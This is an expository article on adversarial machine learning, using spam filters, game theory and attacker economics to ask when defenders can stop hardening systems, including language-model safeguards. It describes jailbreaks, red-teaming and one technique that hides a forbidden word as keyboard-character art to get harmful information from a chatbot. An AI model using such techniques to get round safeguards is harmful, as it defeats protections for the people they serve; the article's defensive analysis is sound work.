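# When to stop hardening a learning system against persistent attackers, and what robustness costs in accuracy

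## Who plays the game, and what does each side want?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Such a system learns from examples how to tell one thing from another, so an attacker can either craft inputs that it will get wrong or tamper with the examples. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, date the field's first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a filter. About a decade later, researchers found the same weakness in the neural networks that recognise images, and it now affects the language models behind chatbots. Attackers tend to respond to each fix with a new attack, so the people who run these systems eventually have to decide how much protection is enough.

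In spam filtering, the filter is the learner, the machine-learning system under attack. The company that builds and runs it is the defender, and the spammer is the attacker. More generally, an attacker is anyone who chooses inputs or training data to make the learner fail. A round is one move by the attacker and one response by the defender. Hardening is any change the defender makes that is meant to make attacks fail more often or take more resources.

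### A filter and two ways to attack it

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was among the first papers to model this contest as a game. Its filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which in its simplest form treats an email as a list of words that are present or absent. The filter learns by counting how often each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail. Each word in a new email then adds log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)] to the email's score, so "free" raises the score and a word typical of the user's real correspondence lowers it. The filter blocks the email when the score passes a threshold.

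The threshold for blocking an email depends on what the defender wants. Dalvi and colleagues gave the defender 1 point for each email handled correctly, and subtracted 1 for each spam email let through and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email blocked. With a penalty of 10, the filter blocks an email only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as to be legitimate. With a penalty of 1,000, the ratio must exceed 500.

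In an evasion attack, the spammer changes the email rather than the trained filter. Spammers misspell suspicious words, as in the "che4p" for "cheap" example from *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020), or add words that usually appear in legitimate mail. Adding words seems to work better. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reviews a comparison in which obfuscated words did little harm to conventional filters, while added and substituted words significantly reduced their accuracy.

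In a poisoning attack, the spammer tampers with the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an early case from 2008, in which attackers generated spam with long runs of ordinary words for the filter to train on. A filter trained on such spam treats those words as signs of spam and blocks real correspondence, until the user has little reason to keep it on. Poisoning is also a concern for large models, since an attacker with modest funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. But the question of when to stop hardening is mainly about evasion, because the spammer can keep trying new emails for as long as the filter runs.

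### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that the learner handles correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it handles correctly under a specified attack. The specification must limit the attack, because a spammer who could change anything could replace the advertisement with a note about a meeting, which would sell nothing and which the filter should let through. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the assumed attacker may make. For images, it is usually a distance between the original pixels and the altered ones. In the strictest sense, an input counts towards robust accuracy only if the learner handles every permitted alteration of it correctly. Testers can try only the attacks they have, so measured robust accuracy may be higher than the true figure.

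Dalvi and colleagues used 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. Their spammer earned 20 points for each spam email delivered and lost 1 point for each word added or replaced with a synonym, so it could change up to 20 words per email without a net loss. The counts below are theirs, for a penalty of 10, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Filter and attack | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) | All mail handled correctly |
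|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filter, no attack | 94 | 2 | 96.7% |
| Plain filter, words added | 481 | 2 | 83.3% |
| Adapted filter, words added | 93 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Plain filter, synonyms swapped | 408 | 2 | 85.8% |
| Adapted filter, synonyms swapped | 164 | 1 | 94.3% |

The plain filter's clean accuracy is 96.7%, and its robust accuracy against added words is 83.3%. Most of the mail is legitimate, so a filter that blocked nothing would still score 83.4%. The table also shows that a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. With the same budget of 20, the adapted filter does well against added words and noticeably worse against synonyms.

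Dalvi and colleagues built the adapted filter by calculating how a cost-conscious spammer would disguise each email and revising the filter's probabilities to match. A more common method today is adversarial training. The defender searches for a change to a training input, within the budget, that makes the current model misclassify it, then adds the altered input to the training data with its correct label, updates the model and repeats. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the few defences that have remained effective, though it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

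### From spam filters to language models

Some people ask language models, such as those behind chatbots, for help with serious harm. A model's safeguards are the training, filters or monitoring that keep it from giving such help. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around these safeguards, so it is a form of evasion. The worst kind for the defender is a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on most requests in a harmful domain. Defenders look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means commissioning attacks on their own system.

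A successful jailbreak corresponds to spam in the inbox. When the safeguard rejects a harmless request, such as a pharmacist's question about a dangerous dose, that false refusal corresponds to a legitimate email in the spam folder. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary requests that the system handles properly, so false refusals lower it.

The perturbation budget is hard to apply to chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that replaces a forbidden word with a picture of the word made from keyboard characters. The chatbot refused the request when the word appeared in plain English, but gave the harmful information when it appeared as a picture. The substitution changes the characters enormously but leaves the meaning the same. An attacker can rewrite a request in any way that still gets a useful answer, and nobody has a natural ε for limiting such rewrites.

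Attackers also want different things. A spammer needs volume, so a filter that stops most of the mail does real damage to the spammer's business. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer, so an average success rate over many attempts is less useful to the defender.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which the result for each party depends on what the others do. A payoff is what a player gets from an outcome after costs. In the example above, a spammer whose message arrives with seven added words has a payoff of 20 − 7 = 13. A strategy is a player's plan of action, and a best response is a strategy with the highest payoff given the opponent's strategy. In the notation of *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019), a player's strategy *s* is a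 best response to the opponent's strategy *t* when U(*s*, *t*) ≥ U(*s′*, *t*) for every alternative *s′*, where U is the player's payoff.

The adapted filter is a best response to a spammer who adds words, but its formulas are based on the assumption that a spammer who can disguise a message always will. Suppose the plain filter blocked a particular spam, and adding 20 words would have been enough to disguise it. If the spammer sends it undisguised, the adapted filter lets it through, because the formulas give zero probability to a spammer sending it in that state. The spammer's best response is therefore to stop adding words, and the defender's best response to that is to return to the plain filter.

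A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. With the two filters and two kinds of email, no such pair exists unless the players can use mixed strategies, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose that the defender has only these two filters, that running both on every email would block too much legitimate mail, and that disguising an email reduces the spammer's payoff by 4 points. The defender gains 1 point for each spam caught and loses 1 for each missed. In equilibrium, the defender runs the plain filter on a random 60% of emails and the adapted one on the other 40%, while the spammer disguises half of the spam. An undisguised email then earns an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points and a disguised one 0.6 × 20 − 4 = 8, so the spammer has no reason to prefer either. Half of the spam gets through. *Randomized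 Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) develops this idea for real classifiers, with both the learner and the attacker randomising.

Equilibria are hard to find outside toy examples. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists for a special case, where every alteration costs the attacker either one unit or an infinite amount. Even in that case, computing it requires the probabilities of all possible emails, which neither side has. An equilibrium strategy also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which they called "highly unrealistic" for their problem. Equilibrium is useful mainly as a test of stability. If one side can still gain by changing its behaviour, the defender should expect the change.

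A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Many models of attacks on learners assume this, partly because zero-sum games are easier to solve, but spam filtering is not zero-sum. The defender loses 10 points when it blocks a legitimate email, while the spammer gains nothing, and each word the spammer adds lowers the spammer's payoff without raising the defender's. Dasgupta and Collins report the criticism that zero-sum models are too pessimistic, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) also assumes that the attacker's aim is not the reverse of the defender's. In a non-zero-sum game, the defender can succeed by making attacks unprofitable, even if they remain possible. This is called deterrence, and it means that the attacker would lose more by attacking than it expects to gain.

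Finally, a game can be one-shot, with each side moving once, or repeated, with both sides continuing to move. Dalvi and colleagues mostly analyze one-shot games, but real filtering is repeated. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, describes a spammer who changes tactics to escape the current filter and a defender who then updates it.

### Who moves first

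In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it before responding. In evasion attacks, the defender usually leads. For example, an email provider deploys a spam filter, and a spammer can open an account there to see which emails arrive. In poisoning attacks, the attacker leads because they have to act before the defender trains the learner. Some researchers prefer to model the moves as simultaneous. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2012 spam model in which neither side knows the other's choice in advance.

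The result depends on who moves first. If the defender in the example above commits to a single filter, the spammer sends whichever kind of email that filter misses, and all of the spam gets through. The defender does much better by committing to a probability of using each filter. If the company uses the plain filter on a randomly chosen 59% of emails, and the spammer knows this figure, undisguised spam earns 0.41 × 20 = 8.2 points and disguised spam earns 0.59 × 20 − 4 = 7.8. The spammer therefore stops disguising spam, and the plain filter catches 59% of it, compared with 50% in the equilibrium with simultaneous moves. Moving first hurts a defender whose system is fixed and open to inspection, but it can help one who knows the attacker's costs and can keep some of the system unpredictable.

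Real defenders seldom know those costs. One standard remedy is a Bayesian game, in which the defender lists the possible types of attacker, assigns each a probability, and chooses the strategy with the best average result. The probabilities are still hard to estimate, but the defender at least has to write them down.

### Four things a defender can stop

A defender who declares a filter finished and deploys it is the leader in the game, moving first, and the attacker then responds. "Stopping" can mean several things at that point, and people who argue about it often mean different things.

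- **Stopping a phase of testing.** The company ends a round of simulated attacks on the filter, perhaps after two weeks or after the testers run out of new ideas. Known faults may remain.
- **Stopping the hardening of one version.** Engineers make no further repairs to this filter, although testers may go on attacking it and a successor may be under way.
- **Stopping a release.** The company keeps the filter out of service because its faults are too serious.
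- **Stopping operation.** The company withdraws a filter that is already running.

The first two belong to a cycle that Biggio and Roli recommend to designers before deployment, in which they model the attacker, simulate the attack, measure its effect, develop a countermeasure if the effect is large enough to matter, and repeat. To end the cycle, the defender needs a stopping rule, which is a condition stated in advance for ending a phase of hardening and, usually, the testing that guides the repairs. Decisions about release and operation use the same test results, but they also require comparing the system, with its remaining faults, to whatever people would use instead. A spam filter that misses some spam is usually better than the alternative, because without it all the spam would reach the inbox. A language model that gives one person in a million real help with a weapon might be worse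 than the alternative, even if its developers have no repairs left to make.

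## Why does the game have no last round?

Dalvi and colleagues called spam filtering a "never-ending game", but they solved only a single exchange. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that gets an email past the filter, and sends the email unchanged if those changes would cost more than delivery is worth. To estimate how probable an incoming email would be if it were spam, the adapted filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam emails that this spammer would have turned into that exact email.

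This solution assumes that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, and that the spammer does not expect the filter to adapt. A real spammer would soon notice the adaptation, so Dalvi and colleagues also tried a longer game. In each round, the spammer trained a copy of the current filter on its decisions and designed new disguises to fool the copy. The defender then adapted the filter to those disguises. The adapted filter did much better than a plain one in every round, but play never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

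The spammer in this experiment could only add words, and the alternation came from the choice of words. A spammer picks words that the current filter associates with legitimate mail. Once a lot of spam contains them, the retrained filter treats them as suspicious, and the spammer switches to others. The abandoned words disappear from spam, so the next filter treats them as innocent again, and the spammer can reuse them.

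Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that existing learning methods for changing data treat the change as independent of the filter, whereas spam changes because of the filter, so each improvement provokes another change. They left open how far anyone could calculate the best strategies for a game that continues indefinitely, and expected that people would always have to step in regularly to keep such filters working.

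### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

The history of spam outside the laboratory looks similar. Biggio and Roli describe it as a reactive arms race, in which the attacker studies the defence and devises an attack, then the designer studies the attack and develops a countermeasure. In 2005, spammers began putting their messages in attached images, which text-only filters could not read. After a flood of such emails in 2006 and 2007, defenders recorded signatures of known spam images and used software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers responded by adding visual noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spam bots. Defenders then trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam has since declined, so the defenders arguably won that contest, but spammers kept developing other tricks.

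A purely reactive defender suffers every new attack at least once before responding to it. Biggio and Roli therefore propose what they call a proactive cycle, in which designers simulate attacks before deployment, so that some rounds take place when failures harm nobody. The game still continues after release, because designers can simulate only the attacks they think of, and the real attackers start work then.

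The game also continues after one spammer quits, because the filter still faces others and new ones keep arriving. Biggio and Roli point to a flourishing underground economy and to automatic tools, such as kits for building phishing pages, that let unskilled people launch sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

### A horizon that nobody knows

Suppose a spam filter will run for exactly five rounds, and both the spammer and the defender know it. In round five, the spammer has no reason to save a good trick for later, and the defender has no reason to make a repair that would only help in round six. Knowing what will happen in round five, both sides can work out what to do in round four, then in round three, and so on back to round one. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it requires a known last round.

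Real contests rarely have one. The standard way to model this is to say that after each round, another follows with probability δ (delta), the continuation probability. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

If the game continues after each round with probability δ = 0.9, the players should expect 10 rounds, and if δ is 0.99, they should expect 100. The game will almost certainly end at some point, but neither side can know in advance which round will be the last, so they have no final round from which to start backward induction. The expected number of remaining rounds also stays the same as the game goes on. Players who have reached round 50 with δ = 0.9 should still expect 10 rounds, counting the current one.

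Whether the last round is known affects when to stop hardening. If it is known, a repair that costs 30 and saves 5 in every later round is worth making only while at least seven rounds remain after the current one. If the contest instead continues after each round with probability δ = 0.9, the defender can always expect nine more rounds on average. The repair then saves an average of 45, so it is worth making in round 1 and in round 50. A repair that saves the same amount but costs 50 is never worth making. The defender therefore has no reason to stop until something besides the round number changes, such as the cost of repairs, the amount they save or the chance that the contest continues.

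The constant δ is a simplification, and nobody can measure it for a real system. If a company announces that it will retire a filter in June, that filter has a last round, but the spammers will then turn to whatever replaces it.

### Equilibrium is not peace

Even if the two sides settle into an equilibrium, the defender can't count on being able to relax. An equilibrium is a stable pair of strategies, and the attacks can continue at full strength under it.

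Suppose a filter can watch only one of two channels, such as the text of each email or the images attached to it. The defender loses 10 if an attack comes through the unwatched channel and 2 if it comes through the watched one. The attacker wants to make this loss as large as possible and loses nothing by attacking. If the defender watches the text, the attacker uses images. If the defender then switches to images, the attacker returns to text. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the two sides can keep switching forever.

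The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side picks a channel by tossing a fair coin. The defender then watches the wrong channel half the time and loses an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 per round. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the attacker used text 60% of the time, for instance, a defender who always watched the text would lose only 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 per round.

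The defender loses 6 per round, or 600 over an expected 100 rounds. A known last round would not reduce this loss, because nothing carries over between rounds and backward induction would give the same coin toss each time. If hardening reduces the damage through the unwatched channel from 10 to 6, the equilibrium loss falls to 4 per round. The attacks continue because they use none of the attacker's resources and it has no better option. If attacks used enough resources, staying away could become the attacker's best response.

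### Learning an opponent's habits

The coin toss assumes that both sides already know the best strategy. Over many rounds, a defender might instead learn how a particular attacker behaves. Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020) modeled this in *Playing to Learn Better* as a repeated Bayesian game, in which the defender revises its probabilities for the types of attacker as play continues.

The learner consisted of three neural networks that label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The first trained only on clean reviews. The second also trained on 200,000 reviews with one character changed in each, and the third on clean reviews plus 200,000 with two characters changed in each. The more hardened networks carry a larger penalty for use, so the defender wants the least hardened one that can cope with each review, but doesn't know which reviews have been altered. To choose, the defender's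 program plays the game repeatedly against a model of the attacker, who may send clean reviews or reviews with one, two or three changed characters. After each trial, the program updates its estimate of how often the attacker uses each option. The estimates came within 5% of the true mix after about six trials.

The table gives the accuracy of each network alone and of one version of the program that chose among them. In the program's tests, 98% of the reviews in each set were of the kind named in the row.

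| Reviews | Unhardened network | Hardened, one character | Hardened, two characters | Program choosing among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| One character changed | 86.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Two characters changed | 77.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| Three characters changed | 68.1% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 72.2% |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe the program's accuracy as comparable to that of the most hardened network. That is fair for clean reviews and for reviews with one or two changed characters, where the program is less than a percentage point behind. With three changed characters, which none of the networks had trained on, it is 2.8 points behind. The program's benefit is lower cost. *Adversarial Online Learning* (Collins and Dasgupta, 2020), which summarizes the wider project at the US Naval Research Laboratory, reports savings of 30–40%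 in classification costs without a loss of accuracy. In preliminary tests, allowing for attackers who do not always play optimally saved another 5–10%. Another defender's savings would depend on how much more the hardened networks cost to run.

The game is repeated, but it leaves out most of what keeps a real arms race going. The attacker chooses from four options and the defender from three finished networks, so neither can invent anything new. Each trial stops at a depth of 20 moves in the game tree to keep the computation manageable, not because a contest would end there. The estimates also converged on an attacker whose mix of attacks stayed the same. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might deliberately play badly for a while to mislead the defender.

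Attackers do run out of resources. In their 2019 survey, Dasgupta and Collins criticise most game models for assuming that an attacker has an unlimited budget and unlimited access to data. They call an attacker's remaining resources its "life force" and suggest that defenders could try to estimate it from the attacks they see. An attacker who is nearly finished may be more dangerous for a time, since it has little reason to hold back and may try to do as much harm as possible. A player in a known last round behaves the same way, but here only the attacker may know that the round is the last. The defender's game also continues after one attacker is exhausted if others replace it.

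### Can repairs ever cover everything?

A defender might also hope to end the game by finding and fixing every weakness. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives conditions under which this would succeed. It starts with a finite attack surface, meaning a fixed set of N possible attacks, and makes three assumptions.

- **Effective repair.** If testers report an attack that works, the defender stops it by the next round.
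- **Retained repair.** Once the defence stops an attack, that attack never works again.
- **Persistent discovery.** In every round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding each attack that still works, whatever has happened before. This ε is a chance of discovery and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.

Under these assumptions, a working attack survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and it survives *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. If T is the number of rounds until no attack works, then

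P(T > *t*) ≤ N(1 − ε)^*t*.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, so the defender eventually finishes with probability 1, but this can take a long time. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovery per round, a defender needs 991 rounds to be 95% sure of having finished, according to Majumdar and Chavan's simplified formula, ln(N/0.05)/ε, rounded up. Solving the bound directly gives 986. At one round a week, either figure means about 19 years of testing. Majumdar and Chavan leave the value of that effort to a separate investment model.

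The number of rounds needed grows slowly with the number of attacks. By the same formula, a million attacks would need 1,682 rounds, about 70% more than the 991 needed for a thousand. Lowering the chance of discovery from 1% to 0.1% has a much larger effect, raising the requirement for a thousand attacks to 9,904 rounds. The defender spends most of the time waiting for testers to find the most obscure attacks.

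Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks at once can greatly shorten the wait. Suppose testers try one of 1,000 working attacks at random in each round. If each repair stops only the attack they tried, Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an expected wait of about 7,485 rounds until all the attacks are stopped. If the attacks fall into 10 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, the expected wait is about 29 rounds. The formula also covers imperfect repairs, as long as failed repairs do not undo earlier ones. For example, if testers find a given family with probability 1% per round and the repair works half the time, the formula uses 0.5% instead of 1%.

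The result changes when the attack surface grows. A language model that accepts longer conversations is open to attacks that would not have fitted into shorter ones, and new tools and permissions add more. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar assumptions, the defender eventually stops every individual attack that becomes possible. But the defender may never reach a round in which all of them have been stopped. Suppose there are infinitely many numbered attacks, and the defender stops attack 1 in round 1, attack 2 in round 2, and so on. Attack 500 stops working in round 500 and never works again, but attack 501 still works then, and some other attack still works in every later round.

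An attacker needs only some attack that works today, and no particular attack has to keep working. But the defender can finish securing finite parts of the growing attack surface. Majumdar and Chavan show that for any fixed limit on the length of a conversation, there is a round after which no attack within that limit works. A defender who specifies the attacks in advance can therefore reach a last round against those attacks, even though the wider contest continues.

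### Vassilev's argument about fixed guardrails

Guardrails are the rules and filters that determine which prompts a language model may answer. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that any fixed set of guardrails will let some forbidden prompt through. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, roughly the result that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

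The proof concerns statements of the form "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs the prompt *x*". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless preface to a forbidden prompt makes a new, longer one. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the guardrails could prove it for at least one prompt, however large *n* was. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to write down *n*, so it is shorter than *n* bits when *n* is large. It would then output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. The guardrails therefore cannot prove some true statements of this kind when *n* is large.

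The next step is the difficult one, because the unprovable statements are about the lengths of programs, while a guardrail has to decide whether a prompt asks for something forbidden. A guardrail that can't prove those statements might still block every forbidden prompt. For example, a fixed filter that refuses every prompt can't prove anything, yet it lets no forbidden prompt through, though it would be useless. A more convincing theorem would show that no fixed filter can block all the harmful prompts while still answering the harmless ones, but the proof sets no condition on how the filter treats harmless prompts.

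Vassilev extends the result to real models, which limit the length of prompts. Because of that limit, the forbidden prompts form a finite list, and a filter containing the whole list would block them all. But Vassilev points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits, so nobody could compile the list. This limit on resources is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find every working attack by trying every prompt, though it does not depend on Gödel.

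Majumdar and Chavan accept Vassilev's conclusion about fixed guardrails but reply that real defenders keep updating theirs. The two positions are compatible on an endless attack surface, since the defence in each round has a gap that a later round closes. They can conflict on a finite surface, because the defence in place once the repairs are complete is fixed and has no gap. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge this and explain that both results can hold if the finite surface is only part of a larger one, or if the defender can switch to a kind of defence that the incompleteness result does not cover.

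Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, which is a better reason for pessimism than the theorem. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules to stop them, because the proof includes no method for finding a prompt that works, and a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against new ones. This advice does not depend on the disputed step.

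### Do the assumptions hold?

In the 2004 spam experiment, repairs to the filter did not last. Each new filter learned from the latest spam, so it lost its protection against words that spammers had stopped using, and they could use those words again. Permanently treating the words as suspicious would eventually have blocked a lot of legitimate mail, because spammers had chosen words that were common in it. Similarly, training a language model further for another purpose can weaken safeguards that used to work.

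Majumdar and Chavan suggest a practical check. The defender keeps a growing collection of known attacks and another of harmless requests, and releases an update only if it blocks all the attacks and none of the harmless requests. Including harmless requests rules out a filter that refuses everything. But the check covers only the cases in the collections, so it gives little evidence about whether an update will block a reworded version of an old attack.

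A filter that blocks one malicious prompt may still let paraphrases of it through, leaving the underlying weakness in place. It can also be hard to confirm that the original prompt no longer works, because a language model may respond to it differently each time. If an attack still works 5% of the time after a repair, a single retest will miss it 95% of the time. The attack would have to fail in 59 independent retests in a row before the defender could be 95% confident that its success rate was below 5%.

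Persistent discovery is probably the hardest assumption to defend. It requires testers to have some chance of finding every working attack, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Majumdar and Chavan note that generating more varied tests, as many automated tools do to improve coverage, does not establish this. Combining methods can help, because automated tests and human testers may each find attacks the other misses, but for every attack, at least one method must still keep having a chance of finding it.

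A defender can wind testing down and still be sure of finding an attack eventually, as long as the chances of finding it in each round add up without limit. Suppose that, from round 2 onwards, testers find a particular attack with probability 1/*k* in round *k*. The probability that it survives through round *n* is then exactly 1/*n*, which falls to zero, so they will find it eventually. If the chance of discovery falls faster, as 1/*k*², the probability of survival never drops below one half, so the attack may escape for ever even though testing never formally stops.

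Reports of real incidents can reveal attacks that testers would have missed, but each report arrives after an attack has succeeded. The coverage theorems guarantee only that the same attack will not work again. That guarantee is much less useful for a safeguard against weapons instructions, where one successful attack may be enough to cause the harm, than for a spam filter.

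## When does a rational attacker give up?

An attacker can leave the contest at any time, even if it has no last round. One who wants money will leave once attacking costs more than it brings in. A defender who knows where that point is can aim to make attacks unprofitable, which may take far fewer resources than trying to stop every possible attack.

### The cost of one success

Suppose each attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. Let *n* be the average number of attempts needed for one success. The attacker must make at least one attempt, and if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the attacker is back at the start. So *n* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*n*, which gives *n* = 1/*p*. The first success therefore costs *c*/*p* on average, and if a success is worth V, attacking pays only if

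V > *c*/*p*.

At $0.50 an attempt and one success in 2,000 attempts, a success costs $1,000 on average. An attacker who makes 2,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of getting nothing. But failures give this attacker no reason to quit, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the next attempt has the same price and the same chance of success as the first. Under these assumptions, a rational attacker either never starts or continues until an attempt succeeds or the money runs out. Those who give up before then have probably changed their estimate of *p* or V.

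In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) study an attacker who decides in advance how many attempts to pay for. Only the first success brings a gain, so *y* attempts have an expected profit of V[1 − (1 − *p*)^*y*] − *cy*. The attacker stays away if *p* is at most 1 − e^(−*c*/V). When an attempt costs little compared with the gain, this threshold is very close to *c*/V, so the condition is nearly the same as the one above. The table applies their formulas to a gain worth 10 times the cost of an attempt. It includes fractions of an attempt because they treat effort as continuous.

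| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker pays for | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.9 | 93% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 63% |
| 9.5% | 0 | 0% |

When a defender begins to harden a weak system, the attacker makes more attempts, because each is less likely to work but still worth making. The attacker's effort peaks at a success rate of about 24%, then falls to zero as hardening continues. A defender who judged progress by counting attacks might conclude halfway that the hardening had failed, although the chance of a breach had dropped by a third. Ebel and Mitra call the hardening needed to make the attacker give up the "Price of Deterrence". Whether it is worthwhile depends on the defender's losses.

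### Reuse and the speed of repair

An attack that works once will often work again. If the attacker in the first example can use a successful attack 20 times, earning $100 each time, before the defender repairs the weakness, the success is worth $2,000 and the attacker makes a profit of $1,000. If the repair comes after 8 uses, the success is worth $800 and the attacker loses $200, even though the attack is just as easy to find.

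An attacker can't know in advance when the repair will come. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, therefore give each use a probability *d* of exposing the attack and leading to a repair. If *g* is the net gain from one use, the attack is worth *g* now, plus its full value again if it survives. So V = *g* + (1 − *d*)V, which gives

V = *g*/*d*.

If an attack gains $100 per use, a 5% chance of exposure makes it worth $2,000, and a 12.5% chance makes it worth $800. Schechter and Smith subtract the expected punishment from the gain per use, *g*, so a 1% chance of a $2,000 fine would lower it to $80. They point out that doubling the chance of exposure halves the thief's revenue, even if the defender can't block an unfamiliar attack or catch the thief.

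An attack is now profitable only if *g*/*d* > *c*/*p*, so the defender can act on any of the four quantities. In the 20-use example, the profit disappears if the defender doubles the cost of an attempt to $1, halves the success rate to one in 4,000, halves the gain per use to $50, or doubles the chance of exposure to 10%. Hardening the learner mainly lowers *p*. A defender with good monitoring and quick repairs can therefore stop hardening earlier than one without them.

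A patch helps only where people have installed it. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable systems. A company that runs a filter on its own servers avoids this delay because one update covers all its users.

Allodi and colleagues also offer evidence that attackers reuse their existing exploits (working methods of attacking particular weaknesses). In their model, developing a new exploit is expensive and keeping an old one going costs almost nothing, so attackers wait until patching has made the old one unprofitable. In data collected in 2013 from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, a second attack did not become as likely to target a new vulnerability as the old one until about 800 days after the first. This finding concerns mass attackers,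 and the model implies that an attacker who can develop new exploits for almost nothing has no reason to wait.

Fast repair fails against a thief who automates the attack and hits many victims before anyone can write a patch. Schechter and Smith assume that each extra victim adds loot but also raises the chance that the thief loses everything, for instance because someone traces the attack. Suppose finding the attack costs $1,000, and each victim holds $100 and adds one percentage point to that risk. The thief does best with 50 victims, for an expected 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500. If each victim adds four points instead, the thief does best with 12 victims, for an expected 0.52 × $1,200 = $624, which doesn't cover the cost of finding the attack. Identical defences keep the added risk low, because a thief who has beaten one copy already knows most of what is needed to beat the next. Schechter and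 Smith therefore recommend customising defences for each organisation.

### FlipIt

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, turn the speed of repair into a game with no end. An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a computer. The rules are short.

- The defender has control at the start.
- Either player can move at any time by paying a fixed cost, and whoever moved last has control.
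- Neither player sees the other's moves. A player finds out who had control only by moving.

Each player's payoff is the share of time they are in control minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time. If a move costs the equivalent of one day of control, a player who moves every 10 days and is in control 70% of the time has a payoff of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

Suppose an attacker can steal a password and the defender can reset it. Each theft costs the attacker the equivalent of ten days of control. The defender resets the password every D days, and the attacker doesn't know on which days. A theft therefore gives the attacker control for D/2 days on average. If D is less than 20, this is less than the ten days a theft costs, so the attacker loses by playing. In general, if each move costs the attacker *k*, the attacker's best strategy is to drop out when the defender moves at a rate above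 1/(2*k*).

An attacker who knows when the password is reset is harder to deter. A thief who can steal the new password immediately after each reset keeps it for the full D days, so the defender must reset it more often than every 10 days (a rate above 1/*k*). Van Dijk and colleagues consider such an attacker realistic, because anyone holding a stolen password can find out when it changed by trying to log in. Deterrence costs the defender just over 5% of the resource's value against the uninformed thief and just over 10% against the informed one.

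The defender must commit to these strategies. If both players move at regular intervals and neither can commit, in equilibrium the defender resets the password every 20 days and the attacker steals it every 200. The attacker then has control 5% of the time but spends the equivalent of 5% on thefts, for a net payoff of zero. The defender's payoff is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the defender instead announces a slightly shorter interval and keeps to it, the attacker gives up and the defender's payoff rises to almost 0.95.

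This better outcome isn't an equilibrium, because once the attacker has gone, the defender would save money by resetting less often, and theft would become profitable again. A defender who has deterred the attacker can stop increasing the pace of resets but has to keep resetting. The same probably applies to a spam filter whose protection depends on regular retraining.

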